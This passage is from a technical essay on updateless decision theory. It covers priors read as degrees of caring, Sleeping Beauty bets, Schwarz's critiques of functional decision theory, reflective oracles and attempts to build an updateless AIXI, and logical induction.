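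Dai argued that people can trust a prior inherited through their genes to be reasonable only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating. Evolution would then have needed its own prior, which raises the same question.

The weights could instead measure how real each world is. A prior could still be mistaken, because it might not match the facts about how real the worlds are. But an agent has little way of checking, since its observations could be the same whether some other world was twice as real or half as real. Dai also found it arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others.

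Dai leaned towards the view that all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much the agent cares about each. On this view, no fact about the world could show that a prior was mistaken. An agent might miscalculate what its preferences imply, or its designers might give it preferences they did not intend. But an agent that weights the two worlds 8 to 1 and another that weights them 16 to 1 would differ in values, not beliefs. He considered arbitrariness more acceptable in values than in beliefs. He also conceded that this interpretation only turns the problem of the prior into a problem of values, which may never be solved.

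Kosoy pointed out an ambiguity between the prior and the utility function. An updateless agent maximizes a sum of terms P(w) · U(w, π), so doubling a world's weight and halving its utilities doesn't affect the agent's choices. In the example above, weights of 8 and 1 with stakes of 1 and 10 lead to the same choice as equal weights with stakes of 8 and 10. We therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether its weights represent how likely it thinks each world is or how much it cares about each world. Kosoy concluded that there is no single correct prior, and that the choice of a universal prior is as arbitrary as the choice of a utility function.

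A commenter on Dai's post asked why, in that case, anyone should care about worlds with simple laws, when it would be more pleasant to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people do not have such preferences. If someone proved to them that all possible worlds are real, they would not start putting all their money into lottery tickets. He suggested that caring about worlds in proportion to their simplicity might feel, from the inside, like believing in simple laws. This explains why the caring interpretation need not change anyone's behaviour, but it gives people who really do have wishful preferences no reason to change them.

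### Counting copies of the agent

If a world contains several copies of the agent, the agent also has to decide whether each copy counts separately. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each awakening. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes.

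Matolcsi replaces this question with a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she may accept a bet that costs her 1 dollar if the coin landed tails and pays her x dollars if it landed heads. She will make the same decision at every awakening. The break-even value of x depends on how she counts.

| How Beauty counts | Value of accepting | Break-even x |
|---|---|---|
| Weight ½ per world, results added | ½ · x − ½ · 2 | 2 |
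| Weight ½ per world, results averaged over awakenings | ½ · x − ½ · 1 | 1 |
| Weight ⅓ per awakening, only the present bet counted | ⅓ · x − ⅔ · 1 | 2 |
| Weight ⅓ per awakening, all bets in the world counted | ⅓ · x − ⅔ · 2 | 4 |

Matolcsi uses the method in the top row, because Beauty can lose a dollar twice after tails. An updateless agent that cares about its total winnings would do the same. It gives each world a weight of one half and adds up the results of its policy, so it does not need a probability of heads at each awakening. The method in the bottom row counts the extra awakening twice, once in the weights and once in the winnings. Someone using it would turn down a bet that pays 2.50 dollars, even though Beauty's expected gain before the experiment is 25 cents.

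With other prizes, the answer depends on what Beauty values. Matolcsi lets her choose at each awakening between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number falls below p. If a second chocolate is worth as much as the first even though she has forgotten it, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If having the same experience again adds nothing, all that matters is whether she gets a chocolate at least once. The first option gives her one with probability ½, and the second with probability

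½ · p + ½ · [1 − (1 − p)²].

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.382. Someone who thinks repetition adds some value, but less than the first experience, would be indifferent at some p in between.

If the universal prior applies to an agent's observations, as in AIXI, copies of the agent may have unequal weights. Matolcsi notes that a program producing his observations must describe the laws of nature and point to his place in the universe. If pointing to one copy takes 20 bits and pointing to another takes 30, the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, even if their experiences are identical. A UDT-AIXI that gives weights to whole worlds avoids this problem, but its utility function must then specify how much each copy counts.

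### Why an outcome that never happened should matter

Someone who accepts the weights before a coin toss may still object to using them afterwards. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes this objection to functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017. Like UDT, FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that predictors can also compute.

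Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Under FDT, the victim should not pay, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz responds, "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed." He thinks the circumstances that led to a choice are generally irrelevant to what one should do now. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

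People who refuse to pay usually do better, as defenders of FDT point out, but only if the blackmailer makes very few mistakes. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing 1,000 dollars and everyone who would pay is blackmailed. Refusing is then the better policy only if fewer than one in a thousand people who would refuse are blackmailed anyway.

Schwarz also questions whether average success is the right test. People who refuse to pay blackmailers do better partly because they face fewer bad situations. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. He would compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about. By that test, selfish causal agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He acknowledges that he cannot prove his test is better.

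Even average success depends on which predictors exist. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars. A demon puts a million in an opaque box if it predicts that the player would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge game. If the predictions are perfect, players who would take one box in the original game get 1,000 dollars, and players who would take both get 1,001,000. One-boxers therefore do better overall only if at least slightly more than half of the games are the original one.

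A commenter replied that situations like Newcomb's problem are common in everyday life, because people decide whom to trust by predicting how others will behave, whereas demons that punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about others, their own integrity and punishing unfairness. A causal agent with such preferences can keep promises and resist blackmail without a new decision theory. His answer explains much ordinary cooperation, but because it changes the agent's preferences, it does not settle what a purely selfish agent should do.

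Under UDT, a policy is best only relative to a prior, so Newcomb's Revenge does not refute the theory. An updateless agent that gave the Revenge game enough weight would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. But nobody can therefore use UDT's success to defend it without first defending the prior.

One argument for using the prior even after the coin has landed appeals to dynamic consistency, which Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defines as the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent satisfies this principle and an updating agent violates it.

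Schwarz replies that deciding is different from binding oneself. If an agent could turn its later self into an automaton that takes one box, it should do so before the prediction. But the later self would only be carrying out a plan, not deciding that taking one box was best. He has some sympathy for the view that a perfectly rational agent must be able to bind itself in this way. The distinction explains why an agent would benefit from keeping to its plan, even if it gives no weight to a refuted outcome when it acts.

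The explanation does not easily cover Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, where the agent hears of the game only after the toss. The agent would have had to commit in advance to how it would act in games it had never considered, and Schwarz says no one can tell whether this would benefit the agent without knowing which games are likely. UDT uses its prior to weigh the possible games, but Wyeth has criticised theories that hold an agent to choices it would have made when it knew almost nothing.

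If weights express caring, the updateless agent has another reply. Seeing the coin land tails tells it which world it is in, but need not change how much it cares about the world where the coin landed heads. Someone who learns that she lives in Lima can still care what happens in Oslo. Paying Omega is then like giving up 100 dollars in one world so that a person in another receives 10,000. The agent can do this without believing that its own coin might have landed heads after all. This reply will not persuade people who care only about the world they are in. It also fails for people who care only about real worlds, unless the world with heads is real too.

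### Wyeth and Dai on the mathematical multiverse

Wyeth and Dai discussed in 2025 whether an agent has to take such other worlds seriously. Dai thought Tegmark's proposal that all mathematical structures exist strongly motivates UDT, even for someone who is unsure whether the proposal is true. Wyeth saw no direct reason to believe it. He thought that agents reason about many computable worlds because doing so helps them succeed in the real one, and that treating this tool as a description of reality is a mistake. He also doubted that any practical agent could form preferences over a whole mathematical multiverse. He expected that if one could, agents that care only about our universe would outcompete it locally.

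Dai starts from the fact that a collection can be simpler than its members. A short program can run every program, a few steps at a time, even if most of them are long. A prior that favours simple hypotheses must therefore give the existence of the whole collection a non-negligible weight. Observation seems unable to lower that weight much, because the collection contains a universe that looks exactly like ours. Dai also thought a multiverse would explain why physical constants appear finely tuned for life.

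Wyeth objected that this argument is circular. It treats the program that runs everything as simple because it is short on a universal machine, but the dispute is about whether that kind of simplicity is a guide to what exists. He accepted the universal prior as a good predictor but not as a description of the world. He also argued that the simplicity of the collection gives it no advantage in explaining what we see. If the program for the whole collection takes 100 bits and locating our universe in it takes another 900, the total is 1,000 bits, the same as for a 1,000-bit program that produces our universe alone.

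Dai replied that his point did not depend on Turing machines. He argued that on any definition of simplicity that does not penalise size, an infinite collection can be simpler than most of its members, and that our universe already looks wastefully large. Wyeth granted that some collections are simpler than any of their members. He said that if our universe is a typical member of such a collection, we should take seriously the possibility that the whole collection exists.

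But Wyeth denied that anyone knows our universe to be computable. Physicists have computable theories of some phenomena but no complete theory that is correct. Dai answered that the universe does not seem to contain an oracle or any other process that cannot be broken down into computable steps. Wyeth replied that an uncomputable process need not take the form of a physical object like an oracle. For instance, the results of spin measurements might follow an uncomputable distribution that nobody could distinguish from coin flips. Dai preferred Tegmark's multiverse partly because it would also include uncomputable worlds. On fine-tuning, Wyeth doubted that physicists can tell which other constants would rule out life, or that the constants could have been different at all.

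Wyeth put the probability of a multiverse of this kind at about 33 percent. He thought a superintelligence would probably recognise the idea as a philosophical mistake, though the discussion had moved him slightly towards Dai's view. Dai did not see what argument could make the probability low enough to leave such a multiverse out of decision theory. Dai has the stronger case on this narrower question, because 33 percent is far too high to ignore and Wyeth was relying on an argument that nobody has yet found.

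Wyeth left open whether the existence of other worlds would affect any decision, and thought this probably depends on which worlds exist. A multiverse that contains every possible world would include worlds with Omega and worlds with the opposite predictor, which rewards agents who would refuse to pay. The agent would still need weights to compare these worlds.

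## From 2015: reflective oracles and the attempt to construct UDT-AIXI

A universal agent can take account of a predictor only if some of its hypotheses contain that predictor, but AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can perfectly predict it. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided this problem by using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, later tried to construct UDT-AIXI using reflective oracles and described why the attempt failed.

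### Predictors inside the hypotheses

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why ordinary oracles cannot be used to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it includes AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor has to find out what each program outputs next. It needs a halting oracle to do this, as Slepnev and Nesov's agent does, because some programs run forever without outputting anything. But a halting oracle answers questions only about programs that do not use one. If the hypotheses may use a halting oracle too, the predictor needs a stronger oracle, which again makes the predictor too powerful to be one of its own hypotheses.

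Weakening the oracle does not help either. The weaker oracle only has to give the correct output of programs that return 0 or 1, and may give either answer for programs that run forever. But a program can use a standard construction to obtain its own source code, query the oracle about its own output, and return the opposite. This program always halts, so the oracle should be right about it, but either answer is wrong.

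The same difficulty arises in games. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers players that are programs and know each other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ends. If each could foresee the other's choice, one player would want to switch, whichever choices they made.

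Game theory solves this by letting players randomize, and the only stable outcome is for both to show heads half the time. However, it treats players as special objects that a game's description must list separately, even though real players are physical things like rocks and clouds. With a reflective oracle, programs can randomize in the same way and still be ordinary parts of the environment.

### A question and its answer

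A question to the oracle O consists of a program M, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may flip coins, and it may also consult O. Roughly, the question is whether M outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p, and O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. O is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every question:

- if P(M outputs 1 on x) > p, then O answers 1;
- if P(M outputs 0 on x) > 1 − p, then O answers 0.

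In all other cases, O may answer at random. If M always returns 0 or 1, this happens only when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p. If M may run forever, it can happen for a range of p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. O must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5, but it may give either answer between these values.

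As before, let T be a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were greater than ½, T would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, making r zero. If r were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer 1, making r one. The only consistent value is r = ½. T then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may randomize.

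The oracle does not always randomize evenly. If T asks about p = 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that T outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano also stipulate that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same question. This stipulation later caused one of the problems with UDT-AIXI.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

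Any way of answering questions determines how often each program outputs 1, and these frequencies determine how the oracle should answer. A reflective oracle exists if some way of answering produces frequencies for which that same way of answering is correct.

The existence proof describes a candidate by two functions. Leaving out the input x, let q(M, p) be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a question, and e(M) the probability that M outputs 1. A rule f assigns to each candidate (q, e) the set of all candidates (q′, e′) that meet two conditions:

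- q′(M, p) is 1 if e(M) > p, 0 if e(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if e(M) = p;
- e′(M) is M's output if M halts at once, and otherwise the average of e over the states M may be in after one step, with q supplying the probabilities if that step is a call to the oracle.

A candidate (q, e) defines a reflective oracle if it belongs to its own set, so that (q, e) ∈ f(q, e). The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which such a candidate exists. The set A of all candidates must be nonempty, convex and compact. Convex means that every average of two candidates is also a candidate, and compact means, roughly, that every infinite sequence of candidates accumulates around some member of A. For each member of A, f must give a nonempty, closed and convex subset of A. Finally, f must have a closed graph, meaning that if aₙ approaches a, bₙ approaches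 b, and each bₙ belongs to f(aₙ), then b belongs to f(a).

Every value of q and e lies between 0 and 1, so A is an infinite product of closed intervals and is therefore convex and compact. Because the oracle can randomize, f has a closed graph and convex values. For T, the program's behaviour requires e = 1 − q, while the oracle's answer has to jump from 0 to 1 as e passes ½. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at e = ½, no values of q and e would satisfy both conditions. Allowing every value of q at e = ½ makes q = e = ½ a solution.

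This proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a procedure that finds one in the limit. It numbers all the questions and, at stage k, searches partial oracles that answer only the first k, with probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects a partial oracle if the results so far contradict its answers. It extends a surviving partial oracle to stage k + 1 by adding a question and slightly refining the earlier probabilities, and it backs up if no extension survives. Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some path never ends. The procedure therefore changes the partial oracle it uses at each stage only finitely many times.

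So there is a reflective oracle that is limit computable, whereas AIXI is not. A reflective oracle also cannot tell in general which programs halt. If the limit-computable one could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the program, then always do the opposite without randomness. No reflective oracle could answer that question consistently.

### Agents that consult the oracle

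An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can choose between them with a single question. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of the outcomes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define a program E that returns 1 with probability

½ · (u(1) − u(0) + 1).

This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above ½, and takes the action the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the 20 dollars. The agent never has to simulate its world, so the world can contain other agents of the same kind without causing an endless loop.

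If several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make each agent show heads half the time. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

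These agents follow causal decision theory. To evaluate an action, an agent changes only its own output and holds the other agents' outputs fixed, even those of agents running the same code. In the earlier game between two identical programs, both agents would therefore defect. The oracle allows an agent to have correct beliefs about its copy, but not to treat the copy's action as its own decision.

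Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extend this approach to agents that have to learn about their world. Their hypotheses are programs that read a string of bits, may consult the oracle, and return the next bit. Since a hypothesis may run forever, the predictor never runs it. Instead, it queries the oracle on whether the probability of a 1 is above ½, then flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves the threshold to ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and repeats with ever smaller steps. If the hypothesis outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the first five rounds are as follows.

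| Round | Threshold | Oracle's answer | Probability of stopping in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 1 | 1/32 |

The answers are the binary digits of 0.3, which is 0.01001… in binary, so the process outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + … = 0.3. It takes two rounds on average and runs forever with probability zero.

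To take account of the bits it has already seen, the predictor draws a hypothesis at random according to its prior weight. It keeps the hypothesis with the probability that the hypothesis assigns to those bits, and otherwise draws again. The chance of ending up with a given hypothesis is then proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigns to those bits, as Bayes' rule requires.

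An oracle program can carry out every step of this procedure, so the predictor is among its own hypotheses. It learns the correct probabilities in every environment that such a program can generate. One of these environments always outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, and there it learns to give each bit probability ½.

A reflective version of AIXI works the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns it is in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor note that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real systems that predict each other would have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, a problem Dai had left to UDT's "mathematical intuition" component.

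### The grain-of-truth problem

Economists had studied a version of this problem much earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever and use Bayes' rule to learn each other's strategies. They proved that such players eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition known as a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

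Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider all strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these strategies does best with another of them, so the class contains its own best replies. But the class loses this property if it also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A learner usually has to be more powerful than whatever it learns about.

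Reflective oracles remove this requirement. Leike and colleagues consider all environments that programs with a reflective oracle can generate, and show that a Bayesian mixture of all of them is itself such an environment. For each of these environments, a program with the oracle can also carry out a best policy. It chooses between two actions by querying the oracle about a program like E, whose output depends on the difference between the actions' values. Exact ties, which help make AIXI so hard to compute, are not a problem here, because the oracle may answer at random and both actions are equally good.

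A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. In one Matching Pennies example, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by learning the pattern. But with a dogmatic prior of the kind described earlier, each player is nearly certain that deviating would end all future rewards, so both keep playing this way forever.

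Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a time as if that environment were real, and then draws again, which makes it explore. If all agents use this method, the probability that each agent's policy is within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches one, even if they did not know the game at the start.

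An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may not learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The agents also do not generally learn what would happen after histories that never occur, and may act badly after such histories. This matters more for an updateless agent than for one that updates, because a predictor may react to what the agent would do in those cases.

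Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, corrected and extended these results. The 2016 paper had claimed to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but had not fully proved it, and had wrongly required every player to know that the others are Bayesian. The new paper constructs a strategy ζ that an oracle program can carry out and that satisfies

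ζ ≥ c · π

for every strategy π in the class, where the positive constant c may depend on π. This means that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that π gives it. A player can therefore use ζ as its belief about an opponent and still learn whichever strategy the opponent follows.

With this belief, Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, without artificial exploration. The paper also extends reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number. It requires the oracle's answer to change from 1 to 0 at a single threshold, rather than letting the oracle randomize over the whole range left open by a program that may not halt. These results still concern agents that update.

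### A policy that environments can query

Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain Omega, but it still updates and so refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. In 2019 Appel described an attempt to write an AIXI-like agent that would choose its whole policy according to the prior. Appel had not yet published the algorithm because it had too many faults, but explained the setting and two of the problems.

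Let Obs be the set of possible observations, Obs* the set of all finite strings of observations, and Act the set of actions. Write Δ for the set of probability distributions over a given set. A policy π and an environment ν then have the types

π : Obs* → Δ(Act)

ν : Obs* × {policies} → Δ(Obs).

The policy takes the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next action. The environment takes the observations so far and the policy, and returns probabilities for the next observation. The environment can query the policy on any string of observations, including strings that never occur in that environment. Each query returns one action, sampled from the policy's probabilities for that string.

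Unlike in AIXI, the environment can query the agent's policy. In counterfactual mugging, the environment in which the coin landed heads can query the policy on the observation "tails" and pay 10,000 dollars if the policy hands over the money. The policy's input consists only of observations, whereas AIXI's also includes its past actions. An environment can include the agent's actions in its observations, leave them out, or show the agent what it did in a hypothetical situation, so the framework covers agents that are not sure what they have done.

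Choosing a policy resembles a game with infinitely many players. Each player is the agent after one string of observations, and chooses the action for that string. Their choices together make up a policy, and every player receives the same payoff, which is the policy's expected reward under the prior over environments. The best deterministic policy is a Nash equilibrium of this game, because if any player could raise the payoff by changing only its own action, the change would give a better policy.

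The converse does not hold, as Appel shows with a stag hunt. Suppose two of the agent's selves each hunt either a stag or a rabbit. They can catch the stag only together, and they share whatever they catch equally. If the stag is worth 10 and each rabbit is worth 2, each self receives the following amounts.

| | Second self hunts stag | Second self hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| First self hunts stag | 5 | 1 |
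| First self hunts rabbit | 1 | 2 |

If both selves hunt rabbits, switching alone would lower a self's payoff from 2 to 1. Hunting rabbits is therefore an equilibrium, even though each would get 5 if they hunted the stag together. UDT1 can get stuck in the same way with two copies, which is why Dai moved to choosing whole policies. A reflective oracle guarantees only that the players reach some equilibrium, so the agent might hunt rabbits forever.

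The best policy in the stag hunt is at least obvious. Appel's harder example uses MAX-3-SAT, a computer science problem in which one sets variables to true or false to satisfy as many three-variable conditions as possible. Omega imagines a different version of the agent for each variable and shows each version a different string of observations, some short and some very long. Each version sets its own variable, and all of them want to satisfy as many conditions as possible. The best setting for one variable depends on the others, and changing several variables together may help even when changing any one of them would not. The agent would have to solve this problem across all its possible observations to find the best policy.

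### Sampling an action twice

The game also reveals a problem with randomizing. Suppose an environment queries the policy twice on the same string of observations and pays 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. Let the policy choose the first of two actions with probability p. If each query draws a separate action, the answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If the agent instead draws one deterministic policy at the start and uses it for both queries, the answers always match.

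| p | Expected reward with separate draws | Expected reward with one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In ordinary game theory, randomizing between two equally good actions gives the same expected payoff as choosing either one. Both deterministic policies earn 1 here, so any mixture of them should also earn 1, but with separate draws the mixture earns less. An agent that used a reflective oracle to compare the two deterministic policies would find a tie. The oracle may randomize when there is a tie, so the agent could end up with an expected reward of only ½.

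When answers are drawn separately, an agent can also gain reward by being inconsistent. If the environment gives a reward of 1 when the answers differ, the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which reaches ½ at p = ½, whereas every deterministic policy gets 0. But identical copies with identical observations should take the same action, even if the agent does not yet know which action that is. Appel therefore concludes that the agent should draw a complete deterministic policy before any environment queries it. Reflective oracles do not work this way, because two identical calls may return different answers.

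A complete policy specifies an action for each of infinitely many strings of observations, so nobody could finish drawing it in advance. One shortcut is to draw each action only when an environment first queries it, store the action, and return it for every later query.

This shortcut works if the environment halts on every turn and passes its stored answers on to the next. But a universal agent cannot assume that its hypotheses halt. It obtains the next observation by asking the oracle about the environment instead of running it, so it gets no record of the policy's answers. If the record on turn t always fits within f(t) bits, for some computable function f, the agent can recover it by asking the oracle more questions, then carry it over to the next turn. This method fails if the environment makes infinitely many queries, because the record is then infinite.

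Consider an environment that queries the policy after one 0, after two 0s, after three 0s, and so on, and stops when it gets the answer "left". Suppose the policy goes left with probability 1/4 after one 0, 1/8 after two, and half as often again with each further 0. The probability that it never goes left is

3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · …,

or about 0.58. In that case the environment never halts on this turn, although the oracle still supplies an observation, and the sampled policy goes right after every string of 0s. If the environment queries the policy after three 0s on the next turn, nothing stops a new draw from returning "left". Appel knew of no way to guarantee that later answers would agree with infinitely many earlier ones.

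### An oracle that answers from one sample

Appel also considered replacing the oracle with a probability distribution over complete lists of answers, with one answer for each program. All queries in a run would use the same list, drawn from this distribution, so repeated queries would get the same answer. A new consistency condition would require that, for each program M, the probability of drawing a list that gives 0 for M equal the probability that M outputs 0 when its own queries use a list drawn from the same distribution.

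To prove that such a distribution exists, one would again use Kakutani's theorem, which requires a compact set. Appel first represented each sample by a number between 0 and 1, and concluded that the set of distributions over these numbers is not compact in any natural sense. Appel then considered only computable samples, which can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The set of distributions over these samples isn't compact either, because a sequence of distributions that puts all its weight first on sample 0, then on sample 1, and so on doesn't converge to any distribution over the samples.

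Fixed points can fail to exist for the same reason. For example, a rule that moves each sample's weight to the next sample has no fixed distribution. Sample 0 would have weight zero because nothing moves onto it, so sample 1 would also have weight zero, and so on, but the weights must add up to one. Because compactness was missing, Appel withdrew an earlier result about oracles that let players coordinate their random choices. The result still held for finitely many players with finitely many moves, where the oracle needs a distribution over only finitely many possibilities.

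Appel's conclusion appears too strong for the unrestricted samples. One can count two distributions as close if they give similar probabilities to the answers listed for any finite set of programs. The set of distributions over infinite lists of 0s and 1s is then compact, by a standard theorem. A program that halts reads only finitely many entries, so its probability of halting with a given output within a fixed time changes continuously with the distribution. If the definition of the new oracle also leaves open how it answers about programs that do not halt, as the definition of reflective oracles does, the conditions of Kakutani's theorem seem to hold.

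An oracle of this kind would answer repeated queries consistently, but it would not complete the construction of UDT-AIXI. The consistency condition fixes only how often each program receives each answer, so two copies of the agent with slightly different code could still receive different answers in the same sample. The agent could also still end up with the rabbits, because a fixed point may not correspond to the best policy.

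The 2025 work on reflective oracles does not fix the sampling problem. Wyeth and colleagues still let the oracle randomize independently each time a program calls it, which is enough for the equilibrium results they want to prove. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), a separate essay on agents that are part of their environment, Wyeth suggests that an agent playing against copies of itself would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle. Such an oracle might help the copies cooperate in a stag hunt, but Wyeth had not yet studied one.

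## From 2016: how much the agent may learn before it chooses

Reflective oracles answer questions that no computer can settle. An agent without one often has to act before it has worked out what its knowledge implies, and it can be as unsure of a distant binary digit of π as of a coin toss. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses such a digit instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 had the digit been 0.

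An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars. If the agent calculates the digit, finds a 0, and then hears Omega's request, it can pay only by ignoring mathematics it has already worked out. A coin that landed tails might have landed heads, but a world in which this digit is 1 contradicts arithmetic.

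Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of one, so it cannot represent the agent's earlier uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such an agent has in effect updated on all of mathematics before it starts, so it refuses Omega whenever the digit is 0, even if it is updateless about coins.

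### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction, a computable method that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it calculates further. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, a share in the statement φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. The share is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent. A separate program slowly publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

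A trader is a rule that takes the day n and the history of prices and returns orders to buy or sell shares. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that computes its orders in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n) exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which restates the definition, adds that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial.

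Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has by then risked at most 50 dollars. From that day on, all its shares are worth a dollar, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 50 cents.

Traders can also profit from statements that have no proof. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and together they are worth at least 10 dollars. So the prices of related statements have to be consistent with each other, whether or not anyone can prove the statements.

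The orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more, the market has no stable price. If the trader's orders instead change continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither. Each day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues looks for such prices for one combined trader, which merges the orders of more and more individual traders over time.

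A logical inductor learns many patterns long before it could prove the individual cases. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the probability it assigns to the nth decimal digit being a 7 approaches 10 percent as n grows. In the limit, its probabilities are logically consistent and never fall below a fixed fraction of Solomonoff's universal prior. But these guarantees put little constraint on its probabilities at any particular time, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard the algorithm as impractical. The algorithm also forms beliefs without choosing actions.

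Logical induction replaces an updateless agent's single prior with a sequence of beliefs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The earliest can be almost arbitrary, because the agent has had no time to think. Later beliefs are more sensible, but by then the agent may already know the digit that Omega asks about.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Abram Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). An agent that has to act on day n does the following:

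1. It runs the logical inductor up to an earlier day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the probabilities of that day to compare policies. Each policy is a program that takes the later probabilities Pₙ as input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor up to day n and applies the best policy to the result.

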